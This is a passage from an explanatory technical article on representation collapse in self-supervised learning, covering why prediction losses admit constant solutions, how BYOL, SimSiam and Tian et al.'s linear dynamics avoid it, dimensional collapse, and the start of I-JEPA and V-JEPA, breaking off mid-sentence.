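# Representation collapse: why minimising a prediction loss alone can yield useless representations

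## Why a constant representation can minimise a prediction loss

Representation collapse is a failure of machine-learning systems that learn by predicting their own internal outputs. These systems turn each input, such as a photograph or video frame, into a list of numbers, and are trained to predict one list from another. A system that produces the same list for every input can always predict correctly, but its lists carry no information about the inputs. The problem occurs in image recognition, robotics and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act.

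### Encoder, predictor and loss

An *encoder* is a network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$, the *representation* of that input. (Embedding and latent state are other names for the same vector.) A *predictor* $g$ is a second network, usually a smaller one, that guesses one representation from another: the next video frame's from the current one's, say, or the hidden half of a picture's from the visible half's. The *latent prediction loss* measures how far the guess lands from the representation that the system itself computes. In its squared form, with $x'$ for the next or hidden input and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training data, it reads

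$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|g(f(x)) - f(x')\|^2 .$$

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) is a model trained on a loss of this kind. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which a context encoder processes one part of the input and a target encoder processes the part to predict. Training brings the predictor's output closer to the target encoder's.

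Predicting vectors instead of the raw input is useful because the raw input contains a lot that no later task needs. Han, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States*, analysed a linear system with one useful and one irrelevant coordinate, where the representation can hold only one number. When the irrelevant coordinate varies strongly enough, an objective that includes reconstructing the input keeps that coordinate and drops the useful one. A latent prediction loss lets the encoder leave out the irrelevant coordinate, but it also lets the encoder leave out everything by mapping every input to the same vector.

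### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

Agents in reinforcement learning add another kind of prediction. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is what it does there, and the *reward* $r$ is the number the environment returns. A *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward two steps away counts $\gamma^2$ times its size. The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on, and it obeys the *Bellman equation*, in which $s'$ is the next state:

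$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,] .$$

Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a corridor of five cells, with a reward of 1 for entering the cell at one end and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best achievable value is 1 next to the goal, 0.9 one cell further back and 0.81 one cell beyond that. The *Bellman residual* is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for an estimated $V$. *Temporal-difference learning* reduces this gap by changing only $V(s)$ and holding the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ fixed.

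In value learning, too, the learner supplies part of its own target, but a constant does not generally solve the Bellman equation. If $V$ equals the same number $v$ in every state, the residual is $r - (1-\gamma)v$, which is zero everywhere only if every step gives the same reward. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that the reward grounds value learning, and that latent prediction has nothing comparable.

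A *grounding signal* is a prediction target that the encoder cannot change, such as a reward, an action or a pixel. How much it helps depends on the data. Under *sparse reward*, where the reward is zero on almost every step, the value estimate $V = 0$ satisfies the Bellman equation almost everywhere. *Coverage* is how much of the environment's states and actions the training data contain. If coverage is so poor that the data include no rewarded step, $V = 0$ fits the data perfectly.

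### Two ways to bring the loss down to zero

Suppose the encoder outputs one fixed vector $z_0$ for every input and the predictor maps $z_0$ to itself. The prediction then equals the target on every example, so the squared loss is zero, its minimum. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) contains this argument for agents that plan. If the predictor returns its input whatever the action, a constant representation gives zero loss on any dataset, but it is useless because a planner has to tell states apart. More data or wider coverage therefore cannot remove this solution. A preference for simple predictors cannot remove it either, because the predictor can return its input unchanged. *SJEPA* (2026), a method that looks for compact laws of motion, comes with a proof that the constant encoder is still a global minimum unless something constrains the representation.

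Shrinking the representations gradually lowers the loss. With a fixed linear predictor $W$, multiplying every representation by a factor $c$ changes the error to $W(cz) - cz' = c\,(Wz - z')$, which multiplies the squared loss by $c^2$. Halving the scale therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, although $W$ predicts no better than before. The same works for a nonlinear predictor $g$ if the network can represent the function $c\,g(z/c)$.

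The loss in *Video Extrapolation with an Invertible Linear Embedding* (2019) creates this pressure through a squared scale factor, which favours smaller representations as long as the assumed size of the errors is fixed. Letting the model learn the error size as well removed this pressure, but another term in the loss made the representations grow until numerical problems occurred.

A grounding signal does not automatically stop the representation from shrinking. Han and colleagues analysed a linear encoder trained with both a latent prediction loss and a readout that has to recover a known physical quantity from $z$. Multiplying the representation by $c$ and the readout by $1/c$ leaves the recovered quantity unchanged but multiplies the latent prediction loss by $c^2$, so shrinking the representation lowers the loss. They call the outcome latent scale collapse, in which the training loss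 falls but forecasts of the physical quantity stay poor.

A cosine loss, $-\cos(g(f(x)), f(x'))$, compares only the directions of the two vectors, so multiplying either one by a positive number does not change the loss. It ranges from 1 for opposite vectors to −1 for vectors that point the same way. A constant representation can still minimise it. If every input has the same nonzero representation and the predictor returns a vector in that same direction, every term equals −1, the minimum.

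### Two states that usually swap

Take an environment with two states, A and B. At each step the state swaps with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1, the same transition probabilities that Tang and colleagues use in an example of their own. Encode A as the number $a$ and B as $-a$. From A, the next representation is $-a$ nine times in ten and $a$ once in ten, so on average it is $-0.8a$; from B it is $0.8a$. The best linear predictor therefore multiplies by −0.8. It misses by $0.2a$ when the state swaps and by $1.8a$ when it stays, and the loss is

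$$0.9\,(0.2a)^2 + 0.1\,(1.8a)^2 = 0.036a^2 + 0.324a^2 = 0.36a^2 .$$

| Code | A | B | Best linear predictor | Squared loss | Cosine loss | Can one tell A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 1 | −1 | multiply by −0.8 | 0.36 | −0.8 | yes |
| $a = 0.1$ | 0.1 | −0.1 | multiply by −0.8 | 0.0036 | −0.8 | yes |
| $a = 0$ | 0 | 0 | any | 0 | undefined | no |
| constant | 1 | 1 | multiply by 1 | 0 | −1 | no |

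Reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the squared loss a hundredfold with the same predictor, even though multiplying the small code by ten recovers the large one. The cosine loss stays at −0.8 because the predicted direction is right nine times in ten. The constant code has a lower loss than both informative codes under either measure.

No predictor can get below $0.36a^2$. The best guess under squared error is the average of the next representation given the current one, and multiplying by −0.8 already produces it. The remaining loss is the variance of the next representation around that average, which equals the environment's own randomness times $a^2$. Only the encoder can remove it, by shrinking $a$ to zero. More generally, for any two codes $p$ and $q$ and a predictor that may add an offset, the lowest loss is $0.09\,(p-q)^2$, which depends only on the distance between the codes.

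*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) treats the general case. The ideal loss compares the predictor's output with the *average* next representation, and in the two-state example it is zero at every $a$. The loss used in practice compares the output with a single sampled next representation, and it is an upper bound on the ideal loss. Estimating the ideal loss without bias would take two independent next states from the same starting point, and a recorded trajectory usually has only one. In a deterministic environment the two losses are equal. If A and B swapped every time, a predictor that multiplies by −1 would give zero loss at every $a$, so the informative codes would have the same loss as the constant instead of a higher one.

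The code could also include a second number that marks something fixed, such as which of two buildings the agent is in. Because this number never changes, its current value predicts its next one exactly, so it adds nothing to the loss and can stay large, while the swapping number still adds $0.36a^2$. Setting $a = 0$ brings the total to zero and leaves a code that differs between buildings but no longer represents the only thing that changes over time. Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, found something similar in models that control robots. Even where safeguards kept the representations diverse across scenes, the encoder progressively lost information about how scenes change, which they call a slow-feature shortcut.

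### Complete and dimensional collapse

In *complete collapse*, every input gets the same representation. In *dimensional collapse*, representations differ, but only along some of the available dimensions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) reports dimensional collapse in SimCLR, an image network whose loss pushes the representations of different pictures apart. That push prevents complete collapse, but the 128-dimensional representations still did not vary at all in some directions.

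*Effective rank* measures how many dimensions the representations really use. De Melo Costa and colleagues compute it by stacking the representations of many inputs into a matrix and taking its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much of the data lies along each of the matrix's main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and

$$\mathrm{ERank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

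Effective rank is 1 when a single direction holds everything and equals the number of dimensions when all of them hold equal shares. Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.38. Because the formula divides by the total, effective rank does not change when all representations shrink together, so it can detect lost directions but not lost scale. Zhao and colleagues caution that a high effective rank need not mean more informative representations, although a very low one does indicate collapse.

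Collapse has been measured in robot models. Without any safeguard, the effective rank of the representation fell to 1.034, even though the encoder also received a grounding signal through gradients from predicting the robot's actions. The resulting policy succeeded on 69.95% of a standard set of simulated tasks and 2.18% of variants with changes such as different lighting, cameras or object layouts. A model trained on actions alone, with no visual prediction, scored 71.95% and 2.09%, so the collapsed prediction term gave no measurable benefit. When a slowly moving copy of the encoder supplied the targets, success rose to 94.05% on the standard tasks and 30.43% on the variants.

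*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) distinguishes three failures that can occur independently: a constant encoder with zero loss, a low effective rank with a loss above zero, and representations of reasonable rank from which a linear classifier still cannot identify what a picture shows.

### Where the target comes from

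With an *online target*, gradients flow through both the target and the prediction, so training can move the target towards the prediction. In the two-state example, with the predictor at −0.8, the gradient on $a$ is $0.72a$, so each gradient descent step makes $a$ smaller. *Stop-gradient* means treating the target as a fixed number when computing the gradient.

An *EMA target* comes from a copy of the encoder whose weights are an exponential moving average of the encoder's past weights. At each step, each weight in the copy might become 99.9% of its previous value plus 0.1% of the encoder's current value. Reinforcement learning uses a similar method, the *target network*, which is a delayed copy of a network that supplies its training targets. Murphy credits the target network to the 2015 DQN paper, in which agents learned to play Atari games.

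Stop-gradient changes the path that training takes (in the two-state example it turns the gradient of $0.72a$ into zero), but it leaves the value of the loss alone. Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, gives a short proof for a network that reads a picture patch by patch and predicts the next patch's representation:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\cos\big(h(z_1,\dots,z_t),\ \mathrm{sg}(z_{t+1})\big)\big],$$

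where $h$ is the predictor and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the stop-gradient. No cosine exceeds 1, so $L$ cannot fall below −1. Let the encoder return one nonzero vector $z_0$ for every patch, and let $h$ return a vector in the direction of $z_0$. Every cosine is then 1 and $L = -1$, the minimum. The operation $\mathrm{sg}$ affects derivatives only, so the value is the same with it or without it.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the squared loss, which a constant encoder reduces to zero with the stop-gradient in place. Because the prediction error is zero, the gradient is zero too, so gradient descent on that loss cannot leave the constant solution once it gets there. They also show that an EMA target does not guarantee protection from collapse at the end of training. If the encoder's weights converge, the averaged copy converges to the same weights, so a collapsed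 encoder ends up with a collapsed copy.

A low loss is therefore no evidence of a good representation, and Hong has small experiments in which a lower loss came with a worse representation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network with stop-gradient finished with a loss of −0.926 and an effective rank of 17.1 for its patch representations. A linear classifier on its internal states identified 87.3% of digits correctly. Without stop-gradient, the loss was a perfect −1.000, but the rank was 4.0 and the accuracy 60.0%.

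On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, removing stop-gradient again brought the loss to its minimum and cut the rank from 21.0 to 2.1, but accuracy barely changed (32.2% with stop-gradient, 32.7% without). A classifier on raw pixels scored 32.1%, so the network had learned little in the short training run that collapse could destroy. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the direction of the MNIST gap is more trustworthy than its size. Another MNIST network kept stop-gradient but predicted the current patch instead of the next one, which it can do by copying. It also reached a loss of −1.000, with a respectable rank of 14.6 and an accuracy of 50.1%. The MNIST network that predicted the next patch with stop-gradient had the worst loss of the three but the best representation.

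## Image networks that predict a second view: BYOL and SimSiam

With stop-gradient and EMA targets, the constant solution is still a minimum of the loss, but training may never reach it. Two image networks from 2020 showed that in practice it often does not. These were BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), from DeepMind, and SimSiam (a "simple Siamese" network), from Facebook's AI research group. Both learn from unlabelled photographs by predicting representations that they compute themselves, and neither has a loss term that pushes representations apart.

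### Two altered copies of one picture

Both methods begin with two altered copies, or *views*, of the same photograph. Each view is a random crop, resized, with distorted colours, and sometimes flipped or blurred. One view of a bicycle might show a wheel in greenish light, and the other the handlebars in grey. Their pixels have little in common, so a network that must predict one view's representation from the other's does best to encode what the views share.

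Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, describe a training step of BYOL that goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns one view into a representation of 2,048 numbers. A small network called the *projector* reduces these to 256 numbers, $z_1$.
2. The predictor $q$, another small network, turns $z_1$ into a guess $q(z_1)$.
3. A separate copy of the encoder and projector, the target network, turns the other view into $z_2'$.
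4. The loss is the squared distance between guess and target after scaling both to length 1, which equals $2 - 2\cos(q(z_1), z_2')$.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder, projector and predictor but leaves the target network alone. The target network's weights $\xi$ follow those of the trained encoder and projector, $\theta$, as an EMA: $\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$.

The views also swap roles to give a second loss, and training minimises the sum of the two. The decay rate $\tau$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so the target changes more and more slowly. After training, only the encoder is used.

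The idea for BYOL came from an experiment in which Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of a second network with random, frozen weights. They compared the two by *linear evaluation*, which freezes an encoder and trains a linear classifier on its representations, here to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The random network reached 1.4% accuracy, and the network trained to predict it reached 18.8%. Predicting a poor representation can therefore produce a better one, and BYOL repeats the improvement by updating the target to follow the encoder.

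SimSiam does without the second network. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, pass both views through the same encoder and projector, together written $f$, so that $z_1 = f(x_1)$ and $z_2 = f(x_2)$. With $h$ for the predictor and $\mathrm{sg}$ for stop-gradient, the loss is

$$L = -\tfrac12\cos\big(h(z_1),\ \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) - \tfrac12\cos\big(h(z_2),\ \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big).$$

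Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also pull the two views of a picture together, but their loss has an additional term that pushes different pictures apart:

$$-\frac{\cos(z, z')}{T} + \log\sum_{i}\exp\frac{\cos(z, z_i)}{T}.$$

Here $z'$ is the other view's projection, the $z_i$ are $z'$ and the projections of the other pictures, and $T$ is a fixed number called the temperature. If the encoder is constant, every cosine is 1 and the loss equals the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is what random guessing gives. In BYOL and SimSiam, the same constant encoder achieves the lowest possible loss.

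SimCLR pushes the representations of different pictures apart, which has two drawbacks. Its accuracy falls quickly when each training step has few pictures to compare, and it depends on the choice of alterations. (Spread regularisers such as VICReg and SIGReg keep representations apart without comparing pairs of pictures.) When the views differ only by random cropping, two crops of one picture still share most of their colours, so the network can tell it from other pictures by colour alone. With only cropping, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 40.3% and BYOL's from 72.5% to 59.4%. With the standard alterations and 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), BYOL reached 74.3%, SimCLR 69.3%, and the same network trained with labels 76.5%.

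### Removing one part at a time

Each team removed or changed parts of its own method and repeated the linear evaluation on ImageNet, where random guessing scores 0.1%. Chen and He trained for 100 epochs and Grill and colleagues trained for 300, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

| Method | Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | complete | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | no stop-gradient | 0.1% |
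| SimSiam | no predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | predictor frozen at its random starting weights | 1.5% |
| BYOL | target never updated ($\tau = 1$) | 18.8% |
| BYOL | $\tau = 0.999$ | 69.8% |
| BYOL | $\tau = 0.99$ | 72.5% |
| BYOL | $\tau = 0.9$ | 68.4% |
| BYOL | target copied from the encoder at every step ($\tau = 0$) | 0.3% |
| BYOL | no predictor | 0.2% |

A network can score 0.1% accuracy because its outputs collapsed or because its training diverged. To tell these apart, Chen and He scaled the outputs to length 1 and measured the standard deviation of each output number across pictures. Without stop-gradient, the loss reached its minimum of −1 almost at once and the standard deviation fell to zero. With stop-gradient, the standard deviation stayed near $1/\sqrt{d}$, the value expected if outputs of $d$ numbers are scattered evenly in all directions. Training with the frozen predictor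 also failed, but the loss stayed high and the outputs did not collapse.

Some algebra shows why SimSiam needs its predictor $h$. Without it, the two halves of the loss become $-\tfrac12\cos(z_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2))$ and $-\tfrac12\cos(z_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1))$. One half sends a gradient through $z_1$ and the other through $z_2$. Together they give exactly half the gradient of $-\cos(z_1, z_2)$ without a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient then changes only the step size, and the network collapses. Chen and He found that using only one half of the loss also fails without the predictor, but this algebra does not apply to that case.

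BYOL with $\tau = 0$ is almost the same method as SimSiam, yet it scored 0.3% while SimSiam works, largely because of how the predictor is trained. Grill and colleagues removed the target network and still reached 66.5% when the predictor learned faster than the rest of the network. Recomputing the best linear predictor for every batch (the group of pictures that training processes together) gave 52.5%, but speeding up both the projector and the predictor gave only about 25%. An EMA target is therefore not necessary for avoiding collapse, although it may improve accuracy in long runs. In Chen and He's comparison, SimSiam scored 68.1% and BYOL 66.5% after 100 epochs, but after 800 epochs SimSiam scored 71.3% and BYOL 74.3%.

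The two teams offered different explanations. Grill and colleagues considered a predictor that is always optimal. The remaining error is then the variance of the target given $z_1$, as in the two-state example. Removing information from $z_1$ can never reduce that variance, so while the target stays fixed, the encoder cannot lower the error by becoming constant. They conjectured that the constant solutions are unstable.

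Chen and He compared SimSiam to *k*-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. In their account, each picture has its own target vector, ideally its representation averaged over many alterations, and training alternates between fitting the encoder to these vectors and recomputing them. They proposed that the predictor makes up for using a single alteration instead of the average. To test this, they removed the predictor and used a running average of each picture's representation as its target. Accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 0.1% when they removed the predictor without adding the running average. They said their account describes the problem SimSiam may be solving but does not explain why it avoids collapse.

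### The dispute over batch normalisation

Both methods used *batch normalisation*, a layer that rescales each number inside the network by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. The output for one picture then depends on the other pictures in the batch, which raised the possibility that BYOL compares pictures after all. Imbue, an AI company, argued this in *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020). Its own copy of BYOL had performed no better than an untrained network because the projector and predictor lacked batch normalisation.

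Imbue trained a small network for ten epochs on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 57.7% with batch normalisation in both the projector and the predictor, and 28.3% with no normalisation in either, compared with 28.8% for a random network. Layer normalisation, which rescales each picture's numbers without using other pictures, gave 29.4%. Without normalisation, the outputs for different pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction. With batch normalisation, the similarity was 0.88 for two views of one picture and 0.27 for different pictures.

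In Imbue's interpretation, batch normalisation removes whatever the pictures in a batch have in common, so the outputs cannot all be equal, and BYOL in effect compares each picture with the average picture. But the post also gives evidence against a strict version of that claim. A network with no batch normalisation anywhere still learned something with a different optimiser or with *weight decay* (a steady pull of every weight towards zero), though the results were much worse and depended on careful tuning.

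Richemond, Grill and colleagues at DeepMind responded in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020). They confirmed the observation. Standard BYOL scored 0.1% on ImageNet with all batch normalisation removed. With layer normalisation throughout, BYOL also scored 0.1%, while SimCLR scored 68.0%. They then tested the explanation with two networks that never compute batch statistics during training.

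One network trained without normalisation, with its starting scales set from the statistics of a single batch run through it beforehand. It reached 65.7% accuracy after 1,000 epochs, against 74.3% for ordinary BYOL. The other network replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales groups of numbers within one picture, and weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights. It reached 73.9%, although with retuned settings, including a weight decay fifty times smaller.

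BYOL reached 73.9% with a network that cannot see the rest of the batch, so it does not need to compare images to avoid collapse. Richemond and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation mainly corrects badly scaled starting weights, which hurt BYOL twice because its initial outputs are also its initial targets. The SimSiam experiments also suggest that batch normalisation is not what prevents collapse. Chen and He used the same batch normalisation with and without stop-gradient, and only the run without stop-gradient collapsed. Removing batch normalisation from SimSiam's projector and predictor cut accuracy to 34.6% but did not cause collapse.

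### A linear model of the training path

If batch comparisons do not prevent collapse, the explanation has to lie in the path that training takes. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) works out this explanation for networks simple enough to solve, in which the encoder, predictor and target network are matrices and training moves in infinitely small steps.

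The mechanism already appears when every matrix is a single number. Let the encoder multiply its input by $w$ and the predictor multiply by $p$. The pictures have variance 1, and each view adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Weight decay has strength $\eta$. If gradients flow through the target, the encoder changes at the rate

$$\dot w = -\big[(p-1)^2 + \sigma^2(p^2+1) + \eta\big]\,w .$$

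The bracket is positive whenever there is any noise or weight decay, whatever the predictor does, so $w$ shrinks to zero. With stop-gradient, as in SimSiam, the rate is

$$\dot w = p\,\big[1 - (1+\sigma^2)\,p\big]\,w - \eta w .$$

Now $w$ can grow. The best linear predictor is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is below 1 because the input view is noisy. As long as $p$ is positive and below that value, the predictions are too small, and the encoder reduces the error by making its outputs larger. When $p$ equals the best predictor, the growth term is zero, as it was in the two-state example; Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents in reinforcement learning. Without a predictor, $p$ stays at 1, $w$ changes at the rate $-(\sigma^2 + \eta)w$, and the encoder collapses even with stop-gradient.

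The predictor changes too, and weight decay ties the two together until $w^2 = p^2$ (when both learn at the same speed). Then

$$\dot p = p^2\big[1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big] - \eta p .$$

When $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.15$, the right-hand side is zero at $p = 0$, $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.6$. If $p$ starts above 0.2, training settles at 0.6 with a working representation. If it starts between 0 and 0.2, it collapses to zero. Once $\eta$ exceeds 0.2, only the collapsed solution remains. The same loss and stop-gradient can thus lead to either outcome, depending on the initial weights and the weight decay.

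With actual matrices, Tian and colleagues obtain one such pair of equations for each direction of the representation, under three simplifying assumptions. The target network's weights must be a multiple of the encoder's, the data and the noise from the alterations must each vary equally in all directions, and the predictor matrix must be symmetric. Under these assumptions, and provided that a certain matrix stays positive, the predictor's main directions line up with those of the representation, and each direction then evolves separately. Their proof that training collapses without stop-gradient does not use the three assumptions, but it requires a lower bound on the matrix that replaces the bracket above.

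According to the equations, a faster predictor makes the collapsing region smaller, which fits BYOL's recovery without a target network. But a predictor that is too fast reaches its final value before the encoder has grown. When Tian and colleagues installed the best linear predictor at every step, accuracy on STL-10 was 40.7%, against 74–75% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent. Grill and colleagues' recommendation to keep the predictor as close as possible to the best one is therefore poor advice in this setting.

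They also tested predictions about symmetric predictors in a ResNet-18, an ordinary nonlinear image network. A symmetric predictor scored 75.1% with an EMA target and 36.6% without one. In the theory, the EMA target starts small because the averaged copy lags behind a growing encoder, and this keeps the directions aligned early in training. The theory also predicts that a symmetric predictor can work without EMA if weight decay is applied only to the predictor, and that variant reached 71.1%.

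The strongest practical evidence comes from DirectPred, which does not train the predictor. Instead, it measures how much the representation varies along each of its main directions and sets the predictor's strength in that direction to roughly the square root of that variation. After 300 epochs on ImageNet, it scored 72.4%, compared with 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor and 69.9% for a trained linear one.

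### Fewer assumptions and no objective

Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, prove that training a linear encoder and predictor with a squared loss, weight decay and gradients through the target always drives the encoder to zero. Tian and colleagues' earlier proof of collapse also required the two views to come from the same distribution and an eigenvalue to stay above a bound.

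The one-number model also settles a conjecture from the BYOL paper, that the method does not descend any loss. Two update directions, one for $w$ and one for $p$, can form the gradient of a function only if differentiating the $w$-direction by $p$ gives the same result as differentiating the $p$-direction by $w$. Without weight decay, the stop-gradient method treats $pw[(1+\sigma^2)p - 1]$ as the gradient for $w$ and $w^2[(1+\sigma^2)p - 1]$ as the gradient for $p$. The two derivatives are $w[2(1+\sigma^2)p - 1]$ and $w[2(1+\sigma^2)p - 2]$, which differ by $w$, so no function has these gradients unless the encoder has already collapsed to $w = 0$.

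Ponce and colleagues prove this for nonlinear networks under a squared loss with weight decay. The networks must be smooth, end in a linear layer and not output zero everywhere. The result holds "in general" in the mathematical sense, so there can be exceptions for special data, but a tiny change to the data would remove them. The loss therefore doesn't have to fall as these methods train, so a falling loss is not a measure of their progress.

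If training with stop-gradient or an EMA target converges, the end point is in general not a collapsed solution. In linear networks, the collapsed state is also a resting point, but the other resting points can be described exactly and are in general stable, meaning that a run that starts close to such a point returns to it. The proof does not cover whether training gets that close. In 10,000 simulations with a one-dimensional input and randomly drawn settings, every run converged, but 7.2% of the runs with an EMA target and 18% of those with stop-gradient alone ended in collapse. Random starting points therefore lead to collapse often enough to matter, as the one-number model suggests.

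Their experiment with real data did not meet the condition. They used the code of V-JEPA, a system that predicts the representations of hidden parts of a video, and trained for 300,000 steps. The weights never settled with either stop-gradient or an EMA target, and the loss reached its lowest value early. Accuracy in recognising actions rose at first, then declined late in training with stop-gradient and levelled off with an EMA target. The networks clearly learned something, but the theorem gives no guarantee for such a run, so the evidence against collapse is the accuracy.

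### Slow collapse from samples that do not fit

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, study what triggers collapse. They leave out the network and train the representations directly. Each sample and each class label has a vector, and the loss is the squared distance between each sample's vector and its label's. The label vectors are also trained, so the constant solution exists here too.

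If each sample belongs to one class, nothing pushes the classes together. Samples gather at their label, each label ends at a weighted average of its own starting position and those of its samples, and the classes stay apart. Now let a fraction $r$ of the samples be *frustrated*, meaning that each of them is tied to all the labels at once. This stands for wrong labels, ambiguous pictures or a network too weak to tell them apart. At rest, a frustrated sample sits at the average $\bar v$ of all labels, and the label of class $i$ sits at the average of the samples tied to it:

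$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v .$$

Subtracting gives $r(v_i - \bar v) = 0$, so if $r > 0$, all the labels are equal. As in the two-state example, this happens because only shrinking can remove the error.

Yao and colleagues' main contribution is to explain the timing of collapse. Samples move to their labels at the learning rate $\gamma$, while labels drift together at a rate of about $\gamma r$. With 5% frustrated samples ($r = 0.05$), collapse takes about twenty times as long as fitting, so someone who watches only early training sees steady improvement.

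They found this pattern in real networks on the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. One network encoded the images, a second encoded the labels, and neither had weight decay. On both datasets, accuracy rose quickly and then fell while the loss kept falling. The smallest distance between any two encoded labels shrank throughout training, and late in training the loss decreased in step with it.

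Adding a shared linear predictor and stop-gradient prevented the late decline on MNIST. Accuracy stayed high, and the smallest distance between labels levelled off above zero. This result comes from a single run of 200 epochs, with no matching test on CIFAR-10, and the authors warn that random fluctuations could still cause an occasional collapse in longer runs. They also reproduced the effect in a linear classifier on artificial data, where accuracy approached $1 - r$, the share of samples that can be classified at all. These experiments use class labels, so they bear only indirectly on BYOL and SimSiam. The model matches two-view learning only when each image serves as its own label.

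In the model, stop-gradient prevents collapse along only some directions, so a network can avoid complete collapse and still lose dimensions. Each direction of the squared predictor matrix ends up with a strength of either 1 or $1 - r$. Labels still merge along directions with strength 1 but can stay apart along those with strength $1 - r$. Simulated runs ended with strengths close to these two values, plus a few near zero.

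### Collapse along some directions only

Chen and He checked the standard deviation of each output number, which cannot detect such a loss of dimensions. Suppose a network gives half of all pictures the output $(1, 1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt d$ and the other half the negative of that vector. Every output number then has a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt d$, as in a healthy SimSiam run, but the representation only separates the pictures into two groups and its effective rank is 1.

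Measures of dimensional collapse therefore use all the output numbers together, as effective rank does. The plain *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values of the representations' covariance matrix, which records how the output numbers vary jointly. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that the usual measures all evaluate rank in some form, and that rank has been a good predictor of an image network's performance on later tasks. It credits Hua and colleagues (2021) with first illustrating dimensional collapse, which they reduced with a form of batch normalisation that also removes correlations between the output numbers.

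*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* traces the lost directions in SimCLR to two causes. The first is strong alteration of the pictures. If the alterations change a feature more than it varies between pictures, the network lowers its loss by ignoring that feature. The second is a general tendency of gradient descent in multi-layer networks to settle on low-rank solutions, even when the loss does not require them.

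According to the *Cookbook*, the projector's output loses dimensions, while the representation before it keeps its full rank. This may be one reason methods that discard the projector after training work as well as they do. The contrastive study's remedy, DirectCLR, drops the trainable projector and applies the loss directly to the representation.

Networks without a contrastive term can also lose dimensions. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, found that SimSiam is extremely sensitive to the size of the network. They traced drops in accuracy to partial dimensional collapse, which they measured with a rank-based metric. Feeding the data to the network in successive portions, as in continual learning, removed the collapse and raised SimSiam's accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points.

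## Masked prediction with a slowly updated target encoder: I-JEPA and V-JEPA

BYOL and SimSiam rely on hand-chosen alterations such as cropping and colour changes. These teach the network to ignore whatever they change, including information some later tasks may need, and they do not carry over easily to other data such as sound. Meta's I-JEPA (for images) and V-JEPA (for video) do not use these alterations. They hide part of the input and predict the hidden part's representation from the visible part. An EMA copy of the encoder produces the targets.

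### Hiding parts of a picture or video

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA. The method cuts a picture into small square patches, and the target encoder computes a representation of each patch from the whole picture. I-JEPA then picks four rectangular target blocks, each covering 15–20% of the picture. The context is a larger block covering 85–100% of the picture, minus any patches that fall in a target block.

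The context encoder processes only the context patches. The predictor receives the context encoder's output and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the representations of those patches. The loss is the squared distance between these predictions and the target encoder's output for the same patches. The target encoder processes the whole image before I-JEPA selects the target blocks, so each target can also reflect the patch's surroundings.

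Gradient descent trains the predictor and the context encoder, whose weights are $\theta$. The target encoder's weights $\bar\theta$ follow BYOL's update rule, $\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$.

In linear evaluation on ImageNet, a large I-JEPA network reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a masked autoencoder of the same size, which reconstructs missing pixels instead.

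Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, extended the method to video as V-JEPA. Each patch now spans two frames. V-JEPA hides the same regions in every frame, because otherwise the predictor could fill a gap from a neighbouring frame, and on average it hides about 90% of the clip. Its loss uses absolute differences, which made training more stable than squared ones:

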